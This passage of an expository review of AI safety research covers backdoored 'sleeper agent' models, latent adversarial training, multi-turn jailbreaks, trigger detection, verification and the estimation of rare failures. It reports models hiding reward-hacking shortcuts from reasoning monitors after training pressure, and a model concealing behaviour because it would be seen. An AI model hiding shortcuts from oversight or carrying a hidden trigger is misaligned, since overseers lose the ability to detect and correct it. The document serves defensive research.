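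If the RSA model contains an internal signal that means "factors found", the adversary can switch it on without having the factors. The result depends on how much the adversary is allowed to change. An adversary with unlimited control could make any model do anything, as Christiano warned. Even a moderate change might make a harmless model look dangerous, for instance by redirecting the part that predicts what a dangerous opponent would do. But under a tight limit, the adversary may miss a trigger whose signal is spread across many activations.

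In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually protected models against unfamiliar attacks better than ordinary adversarial training did, and reduced performance on normal data less. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had the adversary aim for particular kinds of harmful output. They report that this helped to remove planted behaviour without any knowledge of the trigger, which the training in *Sleeper Agents* had failed to do. However, the researchers had to know what kind of behaviour they wanted to remove, and developers looking for an unknown fault would not know this.

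Li, Han and colleagues later had people attack several defended models over a conversation, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). More than 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded, although the defences, which included latent adversarial training, had seemed strong against automated single-message attacks.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how the method changes a model's internals. Language models tend to represent the decision to refuse a harmful request along a few directions in their activations, which an attacker with access to the weights can erase. In Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions. This made the model more resistant to attacks based on other models' directions but more vulnerable to attacks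 based on its own. Like the Go programs, it became more robust to the attacks it had trained on but remained vulnerable to an attacker who adapted.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Developers may not need to find a trigger in advance if they can detect it when it appears and stop the model from acting. Anthropic researchers tested this kind of detection on the sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They asked a model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and used the difference as a detector. The detector needed no examples of the trigger, and it scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers cautioned that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect, so a fault that arose naturally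 might be harder to detect.

A 2026 Microsoft method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, can find some triggers beforehand. Models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the behaviour, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of them and tests which fragments produce the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. This works against someone who has poisoned the training data, but it would not reveal the factors of RSA-2048, because they could not have been in the data.

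Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked when detection is possible in principle. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) sets up a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker is given a program and a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must change the program's output on the trigger but leave it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender then sees either the original program with an ordinary input or the altered program with its trigger, and has to say which.

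If the program belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, the defender can win efficiently. Suppose the alteration affects at most one input in a million. The defender runs the program on 10,000 random inputs and trains a fresh program on the results. The chance that any of those inputs was an altered one is at most 1 per cent, so the fresh program almost certainly learns the original behaviour. If it matches that behaviour on 99 per cent of inputs, it will probably match it on the trigger too, because the trigger was random. The defender raises the alarm whenever the two programs give different outputs, and misses about 2 per cent of triggers while raising false alarms on about 1 per cent of ordinary inputs.

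With unlimited computation, whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of programs is. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs to which programs in the class can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. The defender can win if the share of altered inputs is well below 1/d, and otherwise cannot in general. For large neural networks d is enormous, so the defender is protected only against alterations that affect a tiny share of inputs.

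When computation is limited to realistic amounts, no efficient defender can win against every circuit of reasonable size, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Such circuits can express essentially any practical computation, and the attacker can scramble the program so that nobody can efficiently tell whether it has been altered. A large neural network could contain such a scrambled circuit, so no efficient detector can work for every possible network. This does not show that training would ever produce such a circuit, and a defender who watches the training may have information that the defender in the game lacks.

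The positive result does not cover the RSA model either, because the model's trigger is not a random ordinary input. A fresh program trained on ordinary inputs could be wrong about the trigger simply because it generalizes poorly to such an unusual input.

### Looking for faults inside the model

Christiano argued that real models should be easier to inspect than the worst possible circuit. A malign failure has to use the model's abilities, which training creates by rewarding good results on the training data. A part of the model that never does anything on that data can't become capable. The machinery behind a malign failure must therefore run during training, under conditions where it does no harm. Overseers could look for it in how the model processes its training data, without having to imagine every future input.

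He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem they get, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. The OpenAI model that gave up using code because someone would see it is a mild case of this, although it happened to write down its reasons.

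Shah objected that the argument seemed to assume AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data, and he was not confident of that for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said the systems' abilities may work very well on new inputs, but they must have done something on the training inputs, because that is how training made the systems capable. Shah accepted the clarification.

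The reply is convincing about abilities but less so about goals. Hubinger described a model that is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The reasoning ability behind that change would be active in training, but an overseer would have no hidden plan to find and would have to predict what the model will conclude later. Christiano called his argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

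Christiano's own organisation, ARC, still hopes to make inspection part of training. If its research succeeds, ARC expects to be able to describe a model's algorithms as they form, flag deception and cheating, and train against what it flags. In 2018 Christiano warned that many rounds of such training might remove the faults that overseers understand and leave the ones they don't. He thought developers should treat a single visible catastrophic fault as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

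A training run at Google shows how this can happen. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from the company's full safety report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

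If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, but *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI researchers, had reported a similar effect.

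Written reasoning is easier to change than the internal machinery Christiano had in mind, since a model can drop a phrase and keep the behaviour. Training against an internal detector might be harder to satisfy so superficially. The result still bears on a reader's objection to Hubinger's scheme, which was that penalising unacceptable behaviour would teach models to look acceptable to the judge. Hubinger answered that the penalty has to work only until a model becomes deceptive, so developers would face ordinary overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training signal. He thought that was solvable. But Google's figures can be explained without a deceptive model, because ordinary overfitting was enough to hide much of the fault.

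## Proving that failures are absent, or estimating how rare they are

Even if a model can't recognise tests, a clean test record is weak evidence that it won't fail in use when people will use it far more often than anyone has tested it. Hubinger's formula gives the chance of at least one failure in m uses, after n tests without a failure, as m/(m + n + 1). A model that fails with probability p on each run passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) if all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. By the same reasoning, the chance of passing n tests and then getting through m uses is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that a model that has passed the tests also gets through the uses, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and subtracting that from 1 gives Hubinger's formula.

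After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure is small over the next 10,000 uses but 99.9 per cent over the next billion. Reducing that second chance to 1 per cent would take about 99 billion clean tests.

These figures depend heavily on what developers believed before testing. If they considered all failure rates equally likely, they gave no probability to a rate of exactly zero. Suppose they instead start with an even chance that the model never fails, and spread the other half of the probability evenly over all rates. After the same million tests, the chance of a failure in a billion uses is only about one in a million. Developers could justify that initial belief with a proof, but not with testing.

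Both calculations also assume that the tests and the uses are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the system is used on a different distribution, its failure rate there can differ from the rate in testing, and a run of tests without failures puts no upper bound on it.

### Verification

Verification would replace test results with a proof. A typical property to prove is that small changes to an image's pixels never change the label a network gives it. Locus Lab (2019), a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, writes this as a problem for an adversary, who may change each pixel by at most ε and tries to make a wrong label score higher than the right one. The property holds if even the best possible attack fails.

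Christiano saw two obstacles, which he called complexity and specification. Complexity is the difficulty of finding the proof. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, so 50 of them allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It also notes that exact solvers are impractical beyond toy networks.

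Most practical tools therefore calculate bounds instead of exact answers. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs relu(x) + relu(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1. One term is always zero and the other equals the absolute value of x, so the output never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, treats the terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts their sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound is too high because an output of 2 would require x to be 1 in one term and −1 in the other.

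A loose bound may still be good enough. If developers need to know that the output stays below 3, interval arithmetic proves it in a few steps. If they need it to stay below 1.5, the network is safe but the method can't prove it. They could split the input range at zero and bound each half separately, which gives the exact maximum of 1. But splitting each input of a 100-input network once would create 2¹⁰⁰ pieces to check. Choosing a better network can't remove the problem entirely either. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification that interval analysis can't prove.

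Christiano described verification as a contest with an adversary who may use impossible attacks. In the example, an adversary who has to supply a real value of x can get the output no higher than 1. Interval arithmetic in effect lets the adversary choose a different x for each term. A model that withstands this stronger adversary also withstands every real attack, and the proof is far shorter. Without the extra freedom, a proof would have to list every input, with evidence that the model behaves well on each. But a safe model may fail verification because of an attack that could never happen. Christiano thought complexity might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and want to prove only an easy property that it satisfies by a comfortable margin.

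Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises one edition, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next for July 2026. The competition's networks range from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with a few hundred neurons to image classifiers with millions of weights. Typical tasks are to prove that small changes to an input cannot change its label, or that a controller's output stays within set limits. Leading language models are much larger, and nobody knows how to write "never deceives its operators" as a formula about a network's outputs.

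### Verification without a written specification

That missing formula is the specification problem. At first sight, it seemed to Christiano more likely than complexity to be fatal. He suggested three ways around it, but none satisfied him on its own.

Developers could train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. The overseer model might itself be wrong, but it never has to run in deployment, so it can be much slower and more thorough than the system it checks. Verification would then transfer its reliability to the faster system.

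Amplification might provide a trustworthy overseer model in stages. If developers trust a model of one person's judgement, they can build a trusted overseer from many copies of it, verify a stronger model against that overseer, and repeat. They would still need to get the first trusted model. Christiano thought this might be feasible if that model had to handle only a small range of questions, or if a simple explicit core of reasoning could replace the person.

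His most unusual suggestion was to do without a specification. Developers would extend whatever judge they use to recognise catastrophes so that it also covers impossible situations, much as pseudo-inputs extend adversarial training. For the tiny network, the judge would have to classify an output of 2 as acceptable or as a failure when x is 1 in one place and −1 in another. The developers would then train an adversary to search for such failures. Because a trained adversary can miss some, this would provide statistical evidence rather than a proof.

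Shah doubted that any of this would be practical, because most verification methods assume that they can consult the specification quickly and without limit, and consulting an overseer takes a lot of resources. Christiano replied that if the overseer needs somewhat more resources than the model, verification should need only somewhat more as well. Shah then argued that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the gap would widen as the environment became more complex. Christiano was not convinced that this holds in general. He thought verification might add little to the resources needed if the property is so easy to satisfy that every model is close to one that satisfies it, and the task takes almost all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the resources needed were not a clear obstruction. Neither of them had an example of a property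 that is both easy in this sense and strong enough to rule out catastrophe.

### Estimating what sampling can't reach

Developers who can't prove that a failure is impossible might still estimate its probability. Random sampling works only if the failure is common enough to turn up. A million samples will almost certainly contain no failures whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so sampling can't distinguish the two. Researchers working on low probability estimation are looking for methods that can distinguish such small probabilities.

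ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one such catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

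Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the events are independent. If they had the same cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that plans its misbehaviour would produce this kind of dependence, so an estimator must find how the events are connected as well as how likely each one is.

ARC wants to use such estimates in adversarial training. The adversary would choose a distribution of inputs that raises the estimated probability of catastrophe, while developers adjust the model to lower it. The developers would still need an overseer capable enough to recognise catastrophes.

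Wu and Hilton (2024) reported the first experiments in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). To find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they ran each model on more than four billion samples of each kind of text, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

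Importance sampling makes the inputs that lead to the target token more common, then corrects for this by giving each hit less weight. If an input is made 1,000 times as common, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Activation extrapolation instead produces an estimate without needing to find any such inputs. In its best version, the researchers recorded the model's final activations on random inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. Like the three-event example, this method assumes that the parts are independent.

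Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. Its lead might have been larger with more advanced sampling methods, which ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says the team did not try. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is infeasible, yet the probability is easy to estimate as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the outputs are effectively random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, so it misses failures that the adversary does not find. Training it to lower an extrapolation estimate could in principle reduce those failures too.

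The ranking of methods also depends on which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method in the same setting. It did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Developers who needed an estimate could not make this adjustment, because they would not know the true probabilities.

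### Matching sampling without running the model

In 2025 ARC set itself a more definite target, the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture about mechanistic estimates, which people or programs deduce from a network's weights and structure instead of inferring them from sample runs. It holds that for every network there is an explanation, about as long as the list of its weights or shorter, that makes mechanistic estimation at least as good as sampling. Given the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimate should satisfy

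(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. Suppose a network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 0.25. With 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01 and the typical error is 0.005.

An explanation could meet this condition just by stating the average, so ARC also requires it to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, and applies the bound to the average error over all of them. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using no more compute than training itself. This would roughly double the total compute, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids catastrophe, but Christiano had hoped that the share of compute spent on safety would shrink towards zero.

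Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. If that probability is 10⁻¹², the bound for a million runs allows an error of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

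In May 2026, ARC researchers including Christiano reached the target for one class of networks, simple layered ones with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes their method. It starts with the statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates approximately how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

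The gain was even larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. If N is a million, that means a probability of one in 100 million, which sampling would almost certainly estimate as zero.

The method uses fewer arithmetic operations, but it often took longer to run than sampling because the team had not seriously tried to adapt it to the hardware. The computation it needs also grows faster with depth. More importantly, it does not yet work for trained networks. It tracks only the simplest statistical patterns, which are enough when the weights are random. Training can make more complicated patterns important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts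 with random weights, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, gives an idea of the difficulty. One model with ten weights picks the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived that error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a model with 32 weights, ARC's analysis roughly matched sampling. For a 432-weight model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC could explain some of the neurons but could not turn this into an estimate competitive with sampling. ARC says it would consider success on this model a major research breakthrough.

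### Rare outputs of real language models

Researchers who work with full language models mostly use refined forms of sampling to measure two kinds of rarity. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so some failures are rare answers to a fixed prompt. Other failures are rare because few prompts cause them.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests. To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change as in Wu and Hilton's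 importance sampling. This let them estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They chose events whose true probability they could check, such as a given token appearing in the output. For probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 answers per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But both models were small, and the researchers had a convenient signal to guide the search, which may not exist for an event such as an agent deleting important data. Liu, Didier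 and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, did not train or alter a model. They used the model's internal signals to judge which unfinished answers seemed likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shifted effort towards those answers.

A low probability of failure on one prompt is little evidence of a low probability on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at about one in a million for the original wording and 19 per cent for the worst rewording. Shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, though they checked their estimates with only 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm the one-in-a-million figure.

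It is easier to estimate how rarely a model fails across prompts when its failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82 per cent of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. By concentrating on the values that caused errors, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. On one problem, two models had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent, though both were more than 99.9 per cent accurate.

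Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, extended this to commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts. They estimated how often a model's answer reaches 20,000 tokens, which wastes computation. Their method works in stages. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of random prompts led to answers of at least 878 tokens. The researchers generated more prompts that passed this mark, and a tenth of those reached 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the next group reached 8,118, and 33.5 per cent of the last group reached 20,000. Multiplying these shares gives a probability of 0.000335, from 3,700 runs. Sampling random prompts the same number of times would find only about one such answer on average.

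The researchers generated the prompts as strings of tokens with the help of a small language model, so the prompts did not resemble ordinary requests. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5 per cent with one set of prompts and 0.93 per cent with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

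### The choice of input distribution

Every estimate of this kind, including ARC's, holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. But if no input is more than K times as likely in use as in that distribution, the probability of failure in use is at most K times the estimate. With an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, for example, some inputs could become a billion times more likely and the probability of failure would still be at most one in a billion. If the original distribution leaves out an input that occurs in use, no finite K exists and the estimate gives no such bound.

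Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could encounter. For Christiano's RSA example, the distribution could include random numbers of the right length, each with a roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of matching a factor of RSA-2048. An estimator would have to detect a failure that rare without first finding the input that triggers it. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be so strict that a harmless model could never meet it by accident, since even one accident in 10³⁰⁰ inputs would hide the trigger.
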